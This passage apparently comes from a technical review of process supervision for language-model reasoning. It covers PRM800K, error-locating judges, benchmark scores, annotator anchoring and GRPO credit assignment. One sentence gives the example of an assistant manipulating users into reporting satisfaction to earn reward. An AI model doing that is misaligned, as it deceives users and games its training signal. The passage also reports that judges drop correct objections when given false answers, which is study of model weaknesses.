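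But first-error marks explain little of the difference between 3.8% and 12.4%. The policy with 12.4% had seen only five worked solutions. A policy that trained on thousands of them before learning from final answers reached 3.7% when an outcome reward model chose its solutions. Uesato and colleagues count these worked solutions, which people wrote for GSM8K, as process supervision too. The fairest tests of the marks compare the two reward models on policies with the same start. Without reinforcement learning, the model trained on the marks gave 3.5% and the outcome model 4.4%. With it, they gave 3.8% and 3.4%. Neither has a clear lead, because each figure comes from 200 solutions and a single solution shifts it by half a point.

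The policy trained with the process reward model wasn't better on its own either. With a single attempt per problem, it got 34.4% of final answers wrong, compared with 31.2% for the policy trained with the outcome reward model.

A reward model trained only on whether final answers were correct matched human step labels 85% of the time on solutions that humans had marked, but matched the correctness of the final answer only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step is easier for the model than working out the answer to check it. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where faulty reasoning seldom leads to the right answer. In other tasks, a bad step can improve the outcome, as when an assistant manipulates users into reporting that they are satisfied.

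### PRM800K and harder problems

Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI collected far more labels on harder problems. Their data set, PRM800K, contains about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems from the MATH benchmark.

The labelling task changed between phases. In phase 1, labellers judged several alternative continuations at every step, and could write their own if all of them were wrong. The solution then continued from an acceptable step, but many solutions got stuck in long series of harmless steps that led nowhere. Labellers also spent a lot of time on repetitive alternatives. Phase 1 produced about 40,000 labels, or 5% of the total. In phase 2, labellers saw complete solutions and stopped at the first negative step.

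Labellers marked a step positive if it was correct, reasonable and easy to verify, and it moved the solution forward. They marked it neutral if it met the other conditions but didn't move the solution forward, and negative otherwise. They knew the final answer but saw no reference solution, because the researchers didn't want to bias them towards one route. Uesato and colleagues had shown their labellers a reference solution.

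Before phase 2, each labeller worked through 30 test questions for which the researchers had already decided which steps could reasonably count as wrong. Only labellers who agreed with the researchers at least 75% of the time could continue. The researchers then mixed more test questions into the work and dropped labellers whose quality fell too far.

#### Choosing which solutions to label

A reward model learns little from an error that it already scores low. Lightman and colleagues therefore showed labellers *convincing wrong answers*, solutions that their current best reward model rated highly but whose final answers were wrong. The reward model must have scored at least one step in each solution too highly, unless the answer check had failed. The researchers repeated this for ten rounds in Phase 2, retraining the reward model between rounds.

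One solution contains an easily missed error of this kind, which even the finished reward model did not catch. In the problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag of five balls, one in each of the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, and Bob then moves a random ball back. What is the chance that the two bags end up with the same colours? The solution correctly counts 5 × 6 = 30 possible exchanges, then makes its first mistake by counting only five that leave the bags the same, one per colour. Bob has two balls of the colour Alice gave him and could return either one, so there are ten such exchanges, and the answer is 1/3, not 1/6.

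This selection made the data very unbalanced, with only 13.2% of solutions in phase 2 ending correctly. But stopping at the first error still produces many positive examples, and 74.1% of the labelled steps were correct.

#### What the labels achieved

The reward model trained on PRM800K chose correct solutions more often than an outcome reward model or a majority vote did, and its lead grew with the number of solutions to choose from. On recent exam questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry, with 100 solutions per question, it chose a correct solution 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the outcome reward model and 61.3% for a majority vote.

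These results don't isolate the effect of the labels. The outcome reward model trained on 100 randomly sampled solutions per problem, which is about ten times as much data, while the process reward model had the benefit of carefully selected solutions. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a controlled comparison with smaller models, in which only the supervision differed. Human labels would have cost too much, so their large process reward model stood in for the human labellers. It counted a step as wrong if it gave the label "negative" a probability above 20%. The same solutions then received three kinds of label:

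- **Process labels:** the large model's step labels, up to and including the first error.
- **Outcome labels from the large model:** "correct" if the large model found no wrong step, and otherwise "incorrect".
- **Outcome labels from the answer key:** "correct" if the final answer matched.

Process labels gave the best results at every amount of data, from one to 200 solutions per problem. Outcome labels from the large model came second. Outcome labels from the answer key came last, probably because solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning are still marked correct.

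The gap between the first two kinds of label is the cleanest evidence that marking the location helps, because the same judge made both and one lacked only the location. But that judge was a model, and its labels follow rules that may be easy for a model of similar design to learn. Human experts make slips and disagree with each other, so the advantage could be smaller with their labels, though nobody measured this in the comparison.

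Lightman and colleagues also used the stand-in to test whether it helps to select convincing wrong answers for labelling. A small reward model scored 1,000 solutions per problem. In each training set, 80% of the solutions were the highest-scoring wrong answers, and the other 20% were the highest-scoring of those left, right or wrong. This was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as labelling random solutions. The selected and random solutions had the same kind of label, so the gain comes entirely from choosing which solutions to label.

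This estimate comes from comparing the slopes of two fitted lines, and the largest selected data set fell somewhat below its line. It also doesn't cover the repeated retraining used in phase 2. When the researchers tried retraining the small selector between rounds, retraining was unstable and the resulting reward models were no better. The method also relies on an answer key to identify wrong answers, so a team whose experts review open-ended work would need another way to find solutions that are convincing but wrong.

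These results are consistent with those of Uesato and colleagues. In the controlled comparison, a small amount of process supervision did about as well as a large amount of outcome supervision, which is roughly the combination Uesato and colleagues had tested. Process supervision did better when both kinds of labels covered the same number of solutions. But equal numbers are the right comparison for an expert's time only if judging whether a solution is correct takes about as long as marking its first error. Lightman and colleagues argue that it does when there is no answer key.

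### Why outcomes can be enough in theory

The theorem of Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, that verdicts need not be much harder to learn from than step-level rewards, puts a limit on the learner's error. If the learner fits step rewards to the totals of *n* trajectories with *H* steps each, the error in the estimated value of a new policy is, with probability 1 − δ, at most a constant times

√(*H*³ · *C* · log(|*R*| / δ) / *n*),

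where |*R*| is the number of reward functions the learner considers. *C* measures coverage. It is the largest factor by which the new policy takes some action in some situation more often than the recorded data do.

The proof works because different trajectories pass through the same situations. Suppose the learner gives too much credit to the first half of a trajectory and too little to the second, but still gets the total right. If other trajectories reach the same midpoint by a different route, it will get their totals wrong, which reveals the mistake.

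In written reasoning, the situation at step 20 is the problem plus all the text so far, so two solutions that have diverged never share a situation again. Suppose there are 20 steps with two options at each, and the data come from random choices. If a situation is just the step number, a policy that always takes the right option takes it twice as often as it appears in the data, so *C* is 2. If a situation includes all earlier choices, *C* is 2²⁰, or about a million, because only about one recorded trajectory in a million makes the same 20 choices as the policy. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie make the same point about language models whose actions are tokens, where coverage of situations becomes practically the same as coverage of whole trajectories.

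Leaving the earlier text out of the situation doesn't help, because the total must then be a sum of separate step rewards, whereas a proof's correctness is a product in which one wrong step makes the result zero. For rewards that add up, Ren and Xie (2026) prove in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* that learning from totals takes on the order of *H*⁴/ε² trajectories to come within ε of the best policy. The known lower limit with step rewards is on the order of *H*³/ε², so learning from totals takes about *H* times as many trajectories. When success requires every step to succeed, they show that any learner may need on the order of 2ᴴ trajectories, even if *C* is no more than 2.

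The theorem and Lightman and colleagues' results can both be true, because the theorem allows verdicts to need several times as much data, and Lightman and colleagues gave both kinds of supervision the same number of solutions. Their problems may also violate the theorem's conditions. Uesato and colleagues' solutions had only about six steps each, and their dataset had over 400 times as many verdicts as marks, which could easily make up for verdicts needing six times as much data.

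#### First-error marks in the worst case

The step-level supervision in these theorems includes a reward for every step, which is more information than a first-error mark gives. Suppose again that each of 20 steps has two options, one of them right, and that the choices in all the recorded attempts were random. With full step labels, a single attempt reveals every right option, because a wrong choice means the other one was right. With only a verdict, an attempt reveals the whole sequence only if every choice was right, which happens about once in a million attempts.

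First-error marks are barely more useful than verdicts on such a fixed collection. To learn the right option for step 20, the learner needs an attempt whose first 19 choices are correct, and only about one in 524,000 attempts meets this condition. But in the setting Xu and colleagues analysed, the learner can make a new attempt after each mark and needs at most 20 marks.

For long tasks, an expert's marks are more useful for training when new attempts build on earlier marks than when the expert works through a fixed set of attempts. Marking convincing wrong answers may help in a similar way, because it directs experts to errors that the reward model hasn't yet learned to detect.

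### Human marks and automatic labels since 2025

Researchers can now get step labels from sampled continuations or from a model that acts as judge. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compares reward models trained on each of these and on human labels. On ProcessBench, human labels gave the best result with the least data, followed by the judge's labels and then those from sampled continuations. Those last two sets of labels covered the same 860,000 examples, so the amount of data doesn't explain the difference between them.

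When the reward models were instead used to pick the best of eight answers, the one trained on continuations beat the one trained on human labels. Each model did better on the test that resembled its training. ProcessBench tests whether a model can find the errors that people marked, while the best-of-eight test scores only the final result. *SCAN* (2025) also reports a significant gap in effectiveness between synthetic and human labels, and attributes the noise in continuation labels mainly to the limits of the model that writes the continuations.

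The finding that human labels rank above a model's judgements is the most likely to be out of date, because it depends on how good the judge model was in January 2025.

Step labels still help in more recent work. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports that its method improved on an ordinary supervised process reward model by 9.2% on ProcessBench, in the same training setup. But Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, which had much more step-level supervision, scored best overall, and a reward model trained on automatically generated pseudo-labels scored very low. This is evidence for labelling steps, but not for having people do it, because the paper doesn't compare human labels with a strong model's.

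Another approach is to insert the errors deliberately. For example, someone could take a correct version of the museum solution, change the number of lunches from 27 to 24 at step 6, and recalculate every later line. The first error is then certain to be at step 6, so nobody has to look for it. Chi and Wang (2026) do this with formal logic in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*. Their program takes a verified chain of deductions, corrupts one step and works out everything that follows from it. For most kinds of error, it also checks that the corrupted conclusion doesn't follow from the earlier steps. Both chains are then translated into ordinary language.

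Reward models trained on this data chose better answers from eight candidates on seven sets of logic problems. Average accuracy rose from 52.8% to 59.1% with Llama-3.1-8B and from 56.7% to 61.5% with Qwen-2.5-7B, although the best rival reward models reached 57.5% and 61.0%. On the math problems in ProcessBench, the Llama model's average score rose from 4.1 to 10.0 with 5,000 examples and to 19.2, still a low score, with 20,000.

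The low score shows that perfectly accurate error locations aren't enough if the training errors differ from those in the solutions the reward model will later score. The errors in Chi and Wang's data come from a fixed set of templates. An expert who marks real solutions records the mistakes a model makes, including ones that no template covers.

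## Models that locate errors in the expert's place

Training can produce far more trajectories than experts have time to mark, so a model usually locates most of the errors. A few hundred expert marks still help. A team can train the model on them or use them to measure how often it is right. It can also have the model propose a step in each trajectory and ask experts to correct its choice. The marks used to measure accuracy need to be kept out of training, because the model would otherwise look more accurate than it is.

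Even a modest set of expert marks is useful for testing a model. If the model finds the first error in 60 of 100 faulty solutions, its true accuracy is probably between 50% and 70%. With 240 of 400, the range narrows to about 55–65%.

### Scoring a locator

ProcessBench, the set of 3,400 solutions on which Zheng and colleagues collected expert marks, combines two accuracies. Let *a* be the share of faulty solutions in which the locator names exactly the step the experts marked, and *b* the share of error-free solutions in which it reports no error. The score is the harmonic mean of the two, known as F1:

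F1 = 2*ab* / (*a* + *b*).

A locator that always reports "no error" has *a* = 0 and *b* = 1, so its ordinary average is 50% but its F1 is zero. Llama-3.3-70B came close to this when Pandit and colleagues tested it on Hard2Verify, their set of solutions to Olympiad-level problems. Its average accuracy was 49.4% and its F1 was 2.5. With 158 faulty and 42 error-free solutions, these figures imply that the model accepted 41 of the error-free solutions and located the error in 2 of the faulty ones.

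F1 gives equal weight to accuracy on faulty and error-free solutions, however rare errors are in practice. Suppose a locator is right 80% of the time on both kinds, and it is run on 1,000 solutions, 100 of them faulty. It locates 80 errors but also marks an error in 180 of the 900 error-free solutions, so about two thirds of its marks are false alarms. As the policy improves and makes fewer errors, the locator's accuracy on error-free solutions matters more.

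### Scores from late 2025 and 2026

*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) compares its own small judge with larger models on ProcessBench. It also tests its training method, TIPS, on AgentProcessBench, which Fan helped create. *TRAJDEBUG* reports results on Who&When and on its own benchmark, TrajErrBench, a set of 486 failed runs. In those tests, the locator's input indicated that the run had failed but did not include the right answer or a successful run.

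| Benchmark | What the locator must find | Best result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProcessBench | First wrong step, or none | o1-mini, F1 of 87.9 | Fan and colleagues, September 2026 |
| Hard2Verify | First wrong step, or none | GPT-5, F1 of 69.7 | Pandit and colleagues, October 2025 |
| Who&When, hand-built agent system | Decisive error | Claude Opus 4.6, 27.6% | *TRAJDEBUG*, August 2026 |
| Who&When, automatically generated systems | Decisive error | TRAJDEBUG, 48.4% | *TRAJDEBUG*, August 2026 |
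| TrajErrBench, customer service | Decisive error | TRAJDEBUG, 52.8% | *TRAJDEBUG*, August 2026 |
| TrajErrBench, coding | Decisive error | TRAJDEBUG, 24.4% | *TRAJDEBUG*, August 2026 |
| AgentProcessBench | First harmful step | Qwen3-4B-Thinking trained with TIPS, 49.1% | Fan and colleagues, September 2026 |

On ProcessBench, the judge trained with TIPS came second with 85.2, although it has only four billion parameters. GPT-5.4-Instruct scored 79.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 79.3, both without special training. Oddly, o1-mini, a model from 2024, beat them both. The most likely reason is that o1-mini reasons at length before it answers, and the newer models may not have done so in this test. Progress has been much clearer among small models. A seven-billion-parameter reward model trained on PRM800K's human labels scores only 56.5.

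Success on ProcessBench doesn't carry over to harder proofs. The reward model Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scores 78.3 on ProcessBench but 37.3 on Hard2Verify. Even GPT-5 identified the right step in only about 99 of the 158 faulty solutions, judging by its two reported scores. These results are a year old, and newer models may do better.

A newer test suggests that models still have trouble judging difficult proofs. In *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) had models judge 888 AI-written proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored highest overall, at 65.1, just ahead of GPT-5.5 at 64.9. DeepSeek rejected 70.6% of the invalid proofs but did not always correctly identify what was wrong with them. Its score on those proofs fell to 55.8 when a second model compared its reasons and error locations with the experts' and gave only partial credit for poor matches.

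### Why agent runs are harder

The figures for agents are much lower than those for ProcessBench, but exact-step accuracy depends heavily on the length of the run. Who&When's automatically generated systems produced runs of about 9 steps, where a random guess would be right roughly 11% of the time. The coding runs in TrajErrBench average 120 steps, so a guess would be right less than 1% of the time. Compared with chance, 24.4% on the coding runs is a better result than 48.4% on the short ones, though less useful to someone who needs the right step.

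Length makes the task harder. *TRAJDEBUG* asked seven models to find the decisive error in runs from two older benchmarks, and average accuracy fell as the runs got longer. The evidence that a step is wrong may be far from that step, for instance in a condition the user stated at the start. But runs of similar length can differ a lot in difficulty. The best system found the decisive error in 52.8% of the customer-service runs and 38.8% of a set of web research runs, although both sets average about 29 steps.

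Agents also make many mistakes that don't decide the outcome. In 50 failed runs, three annotators found 381 errors, or 7.6 per run. One error in each run was decisive. Of the other 331, the agents later repaired 62%, 31% persisted to the end, and 7% were never repaired but did no harm. In one harmless case, an agent counted four search results as two, and nothing it did later depended on the number. A locator looking for the decisive error therefore has to work out what became of each mistake.

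*TRAJDEBUG* locates errors in stages. A model first looks for contradictions at each step. The system discards any reported contradiction that doesn't quote both the agent's mistaken claim or action and the instruction, observation or earlier statement it conflicts with. It then groups contradictions that concern the same thing, such as a delivery date, and checks whether the agent corrected the error. An error remains a candidate if the agent never corrected it and it left a visible trace in the outcome, or if correcting it took more than half of the run. Finally, a model chooses the decisive error from these candidates.

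The method averaged 34.1% across seven sets of runs, compared with 31.3% for the best model that only read the run and named a step. On Who&When's hand-built system, it located the error in 13 of 58 runs, while Claude Opus 4.6 alone located it in 16. The stages help somewhat, but the method is still less accurate than human annotators.

Unreliable human labels can't explain the whole gap either. Three people annotated each run in TrajErrBench, and their agreement, measured by a multi-annotator kappa, was 0.91 for customer service and 0.67 for coding. Models missed almost half of the customer-service errors even though people nearly always agreed on them. Who&When's labels are less certain because some seem to conflict with its own definition, and a locator may lose points there for a defensible answer.

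### When the judge has a reference solution

A model might locate errors better if it were given the correct answer. Han, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Cliff* before using model judges to train another model. They selected 50 correct and 50 incorrect solutions to competition-style math problems. Human experts followed the same instructions as the models and marked the sentence containing the first error in each incorrect solution. The researchers tested each judge with its own solution to the problem, then with a correct reference solution, and then with an incorrect one.

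The table shows how often the judge's mark was within one sentence of the human mark. The number in brackets is the average distance between the two marks, in sentences. The paper identifies the strongest judge only as "SOTA", for state of the art.

| Judge | Own solution | Correct reference | Incorrect reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest model | 82% (1.2) | 80% (1.2) | 73% (2.1) |
| Qwen3-32B | 68% (3.0) | 57% (3.3) | 42% (4.7) |
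| Gemma3-27B | 39% (4.5) | 52% (3.8) | 44% (5.6) |

All three judges did worse with an incorrect reference than with a correct one, and their verdicts worsened even more than their marks. With a correct reference, each judge's verdict on whether a solution was correct was right in 91% to 93% of cases. With an incorrect one, accuracy fell to 81% for the strongest judge, 60% for Qwen and 51% for Gemma, which is about chance level.

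But a correct reference didn't reliably improve the marks. Gemma's marks moved closer to the human ones, Qwen's moved further away, and those of the strongest judge hardly changed, perhaps because it had already solved 93% of the problems itself. With only 50 incorrect solutions, differences of a few points mean little.

#### Checking the answer instead of the argument

Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, examined more closely what a judge gains from knowing the answer. They collected 237 solutions to 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, and identified the first false step in each solution that had an error. Of the 237, 130 were error-free, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 reached the right answer despite an error along the way. Eight models judged the solutions, first without the answer and then with the answer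 and a statement that it was correct.

Giving the models the correct final answer raised their average accuracy at detecting errors from 63.7% to 79.6%, weighting faulty and error-free solutions equally. The share of errors they located exactly rose less, from 26.1% to 37.9%. A program that only compared final answers would have scored 88.8% on detection, since it would have flagged all 83 solutions with wrong answers and no error-free ones.

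Detection clearly improved only for solutions with wrong answers, where the models found errors 30 percentage points more often. For the 24 solutions with right answers and faulty reasoning, detection fell by 8 points, with an uncertainty range from a fall of 20 points to a rise of 3. The prompt had warned the models that a correct answer doesn't guarantee sound reasoning.

Having the answer also led models to place their marks later in the solution. They missed the error entirely in 16.5% of faulty solutions, down from 38.3%, but marked it too late in 34.7%, up from 20.9%. A hurried expert can also mark an error too late, as in the cosine example.

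The most direct evidence comes from a test in which Yeadon and colleagues gave seven of the models faulty solutions and told them that each solution's wrong answer was correct. The models reported errors 66 percentage points less often than when they had the true answer, and 39 points less often than when they had no answer. In 177 cases, a model had located the error exactly without being given an answer. The models withdrew the objection in 98 of these cases when given the false answer, but in only 2 when given the true one.

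Giving the models a false answer alongside an error-free solution also raised their rate of objections by 58 percentage points. Of the new objections, 83% blamed a step in the middle of the reasoning, which made them look like genuine findings. Stronger models were no less susceptible. Claude Fable 5 was the best judge when no answer was supplied, reporting 83% of the faulty solutions, but it reported only 19% when given a false answer that matched the solution's.

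An answer key can be wrong. Yeadon and colleagues closely reviewed 99 of the physics questions and found that 16 had an incorrect or physically defective reference answer. One precaution is to show the locator the answer only after it has marked an error. With this order, the models located 41.8% of errors exactly, the highest share of any condition, but seeing the answer also led them to withdraw some correct objections.

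### Learning from a small number of expert annotations

Kong and colleagues used about 2,000 expert annotations to train a model to judge proofs. The experts noted small, repairable mistakes and marked the first fatal one, meaning one that invalidates the whole argument. In one proof that a circle has the shortest perimeter for a given area, step 5 used the wrong sign convention, which is easy to repair. Step 9 assumed without proof that a shortest curve exists, which is fatal, and an expert who stopped at the first error would have missed it.

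During training, the judge assessed a proof, and another model compared that assessment with the expert's. The judge received full reward for finding every relevant error, less for finding only the fatal one, still less for rejecting the proof for the wrong reason, and none for a wrong verdict.

On 94 proofs kept out of training, the harmonic mean of its accuracy on valid and invalid proofs rose as follows.

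| Version of the judge | Score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 61.5 |
| Rewarded only for the verdict | 66.4 |
| Rewarded for the verdict, reasons and location | 69.0 |
| With additional expert annotations | 66.4 |
| With about 1,200 repaired proofs added | 79.1 |
| Accepting a proof only if eight readings all accept it | 82.1 |

GPT-5.5 scored 70.6 on the same proofs. Rewarding the reasons and location added only 2.6 points, which may be just two or three proofs. These additional annotations made the judge reject more invalid proofs but also more valid ones, because experts had mostly worked on proofs with errors. Adding correct proofs fixed this and helped far more. Models made these proofs by revising faulty ones according to the experts' suggestions, and other models checked the results. Teams that send experts only suspicious trajectories may therefore need to add error-free ones to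 the training data.

Rereading a proof adds little when the model repeats its own mistakes. A single reading rejected 77% of invalid proofs, and eight readings together caught 85%. Eight independent readings would have caught practically all of them.

All of these scores measure verdicts. They show that the annotations produced a better judge, but not that it locates errors better.

### Learning to locate errors without step labels

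TIPS trains its judge without any marks. The judge reads a solution, reasons about it in writing, labels each step right or wrong, and then gives a verdict on the final result. The reward is 1 if the verdict matches the answer key and 0 if it doesn't. The step labels don't affect the reward, but GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, so a correct verdict also reinforces the reasoning and step labels before it. If careful checking leads to correct verdicts more often than careless checking, the judge learns to check carefully.

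With 3,200 solutions and their verdicts, this method raised Qwen3-4B-Thinking's ProcessBench score from 60.3 to 85.2, and the score of a version that reasons less from 63.8 to 77.7. An older method that derives step scores from verdicts reached only 41.5 with 197,000 solutions. The judge needed to write out its reasoning for training to help much. When Fan and colleagues had it give only its labels, training improved its ProcessBench score by just 0.7 points.

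They also offer a theoretical argument. Let *Z* be the judge's written reasoning, *Y* the true step labels, *D* the true verdict, and *R* what the judge already knows before it starts reasoning. Then

I(*Z*; *Y* | *R*) ≥ H(*D* | *R*) − H(*e*) − H(*D* | *Y*, *R*).

The left side is the information that the reasoning contains about the step labels. The right side is the initial uncertainty about the verdict, minus the uncertainty that corresponds to the judge's error rate *e*, minus any uncertainty about the verdict that would remain if the step labels were known. If the two possible verdicts are equally likely at first, the judge gets 10% of verdicts wrong, and the step labels determine the verdict, the reasoning must contain at least 1 − 0.47 − 0 = 0.53 bits of information about the labels.

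Half a bit is far too little to locate an error, though, since naming one of ten steps, or none, can take up to 3.5 bits. A judge that wrote only "there is a mistake somewhere" and was right 90% of the time would satisfy the inequality, because that sentence already gives some information about the labels. The argument connects good verdicts with knowledge of the steps, but it doesn't guarantee that a judge trained this way can find the faulty step.

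In one experiment, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's verdicts improved quickly during training, but its score on ProcessBench, which tests how well a model locates errors, peaked early and then fell. A related model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's longer reasoning improved at both. TIPS seems to strengthen a model's existing habit of checking steps. To avoid the decline, Fan and colleagues suggest stopping training when verdict accuracy levels off and the responses start getting shorter.

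The gains were smaller for agents. Average accuracy on AgentProcessBench rose by 2.5 to 5.4 points across three models, though one model got worse on one of the four sets of tasks. An agent can fail because it left something out or gathered too little evidence, and the verdict is then little help in judging any particular step.

#### The weakest link

In *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, Jia and colleagues start from the rule that a solution is wrong if any step is. Their reward model gives each prefix of a solution a probability that it contains an error, and training compares a combination of these probabilities with the verdict on the whole solution. When training used the highest probability, the obvious choice, the model learned to judge only the last prefix, because that prefix contains the whole solution, and gave the others meaningless scores.

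They therefore take a weighted average in which suspicious prefixes count for more. The weight of each prefix is proportional to

e^(*p*(*t*)/α),

where the *temperature* α controls how strongly the average favours high probabilities. Suppose the museum solution gets 0.1 for each of the first five prefixes and 0.9 for the other five, which include the missing lunches. At α = 1, each faulty prefix has 2.2 times the weight of a correct one, and the average is 0.65. At α = 0.1, it has about 3,000 times the weight, and the average is 0.90.

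Because the answer is wrong, training pushes the average up, and at α = 1 this noticeably raises the scores of the five correct prefixes. Training on solutions with right answers corrects this, because they often begin in much the same way and training lowers the score of every prefix in them. The method depends on this overlap, and Jia and colleagues' proof assumes that no kind of correct prefix appears overwhelmingly in failed solutions. The proof also requires a small α, but in practice a very small α concentrates training on a single prefix.

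The resulting reward models averaged 40.2 on ProcessBench with a seven-billion-parameter model and 37.6 with a three-billion-parameter one. The best rival methods tested on the same models reached 38.1 and 30.9. The reward models scored far below TIPS, but their starting points also differed. The seven-billion-parameter model scored 19.9 when simply asked to find the error, compared with 60.3 for the model that TIPS improved most. Jia and colleagues' reward model scores all steps in a single reading, whereas a TIPS judge writes out its reasoning first.

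Solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning train the reward model to accept bad steps. Jia and colleagues list this as a limitation and acknowledge that their models perform worse than those trained on human step labels. In a separate experiment, they derived the verdict on each solution from PRM800K's human step labels instead of an answer key. At the best temperature, the model trained on these verdicts performed almost as well as one trained on all the step labels. Expert verdicts on the reasoning may therefore be much more useful than checks of the final answer, although giving one can take an expert nearly as long as marking the first error.

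Both methods still need some expert marks. Jia and colleagues used the marks in one part of ProcessBench to choose the temperature for their main results, and both teams needed the benchmark's marks to show that their locators worked.

### Suggestions for human annotators

A team can also show the locator's proposal to an expert, who confirms or corrects it, as in SearchAuditor. Kong and colleagues gave their annotators assessments of each proof and predictions of its first wrong step, both produced by models. They told the annotators not to trust this material by default and to base the final label on their own judgement. They don't report how often the final labels matched the predictions.

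A model's suggestion saves less time than it seems to, because the expert still has to read every step before the proposed one to confirm that it is the *first* error. Skipping those steps saves time but leaves the model's judgment of them unchecked.

Yang and colleagues' reviewers saw o1's step labels and explanations, and accepted 96.3% of the labels. o1 may have been nearly always right, or the reviewers may have been *anchoring*, which means staying close to a suggestion they had seen. A reviewer who reads a fluent explanation of why step 6 is wrong may stop looking for an error in step 4. Reviewers accepted only 66.8% of GPT-4o's labels, so they weren't approving everything, but o1 may also have explained its mistakes more convincingly.

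Agreement can be much lower when people don't see the model's marks. In a study by Yeadon and colleagues, AI models marked all the solutions, and physicists separately marked 174 of them. Where both named a step, they chose the same one 51.4% of the time, compared with 15.1% expected by chance. In an earlier trial with 18 solutions, pairs of human annotators chose the same step 43.4% of the time. If experts who could see a model's suggestions agreed with 95% of them on similar material, the suggestions would probably have influenced many of the experts' marks.

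That influence isn't necessarily harmful, because a suggestion can point to a real error that the expert would have missed. To find out, a team could run an audit:

1. Draw 200 trajectories at random, including some in which the locator reports no error.
2. Assign half of them at random to experts who see the suggestion, and half to experts who don't.
3. Compare how often each group's marks match the suggestions.
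4. Where a blind mark and the suggestion differ, show both steps to another expert without saying which came from the model, and have that expert decide which is right, or whether neither is.

Suppose the marks match the suggestions in 90% of assisted cases and 60% of blind ones. With 100 trajectories in each group, the 30-point difference has a margin of error of about 11 points, so the suggestions clearly affect the marks. If the other expert usually agrees with the suggestion in the 40 blind cases where it differs from the mark, the effect is mostly helpful. If the expert usually agrees with the blind mark, annotators are following the suggestions away from the right step, and the high agreement is mostly anchoring.

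A random sample is important because experts and models agree most easily on obvious errors. If the team audits only trajectories where the locator was confident, blind and assisted marks may look similar even when the locator's suggestions distort experts' marks on difficult cases.

The audit can also include deliberately wrong suggestions, like the false answers in the physics study. In a few trajectories with a known first error, the team moves the suggestion to a later step and counts how often experts accept it. The team has to keep these trajectories out of the final data and should tell the experts beforehand that some suggestions will be wrong. That warning may make them more careful, so the test could underestimate anchoring in everyday work.

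For routine annotation, experts can mark the first error before they see the model's suggestion, then decide whether to change their mark. This keeps a blind mark for every trajectory and shows which changes the suggestion caused. Experts have to read as much as they would without a model, so a team might use this method for a random tenth of the trajectories and show suggestions from the start for the rest.

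## Turning the error's location into reinforcement learning rewards

Once a locator marks the first error in a rollout, training can treat the steps before the mark differently from those after it. Uesato and colleagues trained one step at a time, with a reward model selecting each step from 96 candidates. Newer methods sample whole rollouts from the policy, then adjust the advantages GRPO would assign. In experiments with these newer methods, models, not human experts, located the errors.

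### One reward for the rollout, or one for each side of the error

GRPO compares each rollout's reward with the group average and, in its usual form, divides the difference by the standard deviation:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Suppose the policy tries the museum problem four times, each time in ten steps of equal length. One rollout is correct, and the others make their first errors at steps 6, 3 and 1. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so every token in the correct rollout gets an advantage of 1.73, and every token in the other three gets −0.58, whether the first error came at step 6 or step 1.

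The simplest way to use the marks is to give a failed rollout a larger reward if more of its steps were correct. For example, the reward could be half the fraction of correct steps, which is 0.25, 0.10 and 0 for the three failed rollouts. But every token in a rollout still gets the same advantage, so forgetting the lunches at step 6 gets the same advantage as the five correct steps before it. That error also gets a milder penalty than an error at step 1, because more correct steps came before it.

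The alternative is to treat the correct prefix and the faulty suffix differently. In January 2026, *Save the Good Prefix* introduced Verifiable Prefix Policy Optimization (VPPO). It gives each token *t* in rollout *i* a value:

- *A*(*i*, *t*) = 1 if the rollout is correct.
- *A*(*i*, *t*) = α if the rollout failed and the token is in the rewarded part of the correct prefix.
- *A*(*i*, *t*) = 0 for all other tokens of a failed rollout.

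The advantage is this value minus the group average, without dividing by the standard deviation:

*Â*(*i*, *t*) = *A*(*i*, *t*) − mean(*A*₁, …, *A*_G).

Here *A*ᵢ is the average value of the tokens in rollout *i*, and G is the number of rollouts. With α = 0.5 and the whole prefix rewarded, the four averages in the museum group are 1, 0.25, 0.10 and 0. Their mean is 0.34, so correct prefixes get 0.5 − 0.34 = 0.16 and faulty suffixes get −0.34.

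Cliff, which Han and colleagues published in September 2026, starts from GRPO's two advantages, *A*_cor for correct rollouts and *A*_inc for incorrect ones:

- *A*_cor − *b* for every token in a correct rollout.
- λ*A*_cor − *b* for tokens before the first error in a failed rollout.
- *A*_inc − *b* for tokens from the first error onward.

The offset *b* makes the advantages average zero over all tokens in the group. The setting λ controls how much credit the correct prefix receives and is 0 in the main experiments. The museum group has 10 steps in the correct rollout and 23 in faulty suffixes, so *b* = (1.73 × 10 − 0.58 × 23) / 40, or about 0.10.

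| Steps | GRPO | One reward per rollout | Cliff, λ = 0 | VPPO, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct rollout, 1–10 | 1.73 | 0.66 | 1.63 | 0.66 |
| Error at step 6: 1–5 | −0.58 | −0.09 | −0.10 | 0.16 |
| Error at step 6: 6–10 | −0.58 | −0.09 | −0.68 | −0.34 |
| Error at step 3: 1–2 | −0.58 | −0.24 | −0.10 | 0.16 |
| Error at step 3: 3–10 | −0.58 | −0.24 | −0.68 | −0.34 |
| Error at step 1: 1–10 | −0.58 | −0.34 | −0.68 | −0.34 |

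The numbers for GRPO and Cliff are larger partly because both methods divide by the standard deviation. The methods in the second and fourth columns of numbers don't, and they give each rollout the same average advantage. VPPO moves credit from the suffix to the prefix within the rollout.

### Why the sign on the prefix matters

A negative advantage makes a step less likely in the same situation, even if the step is correct. The harm depends on whether other rollouts contain the same step.

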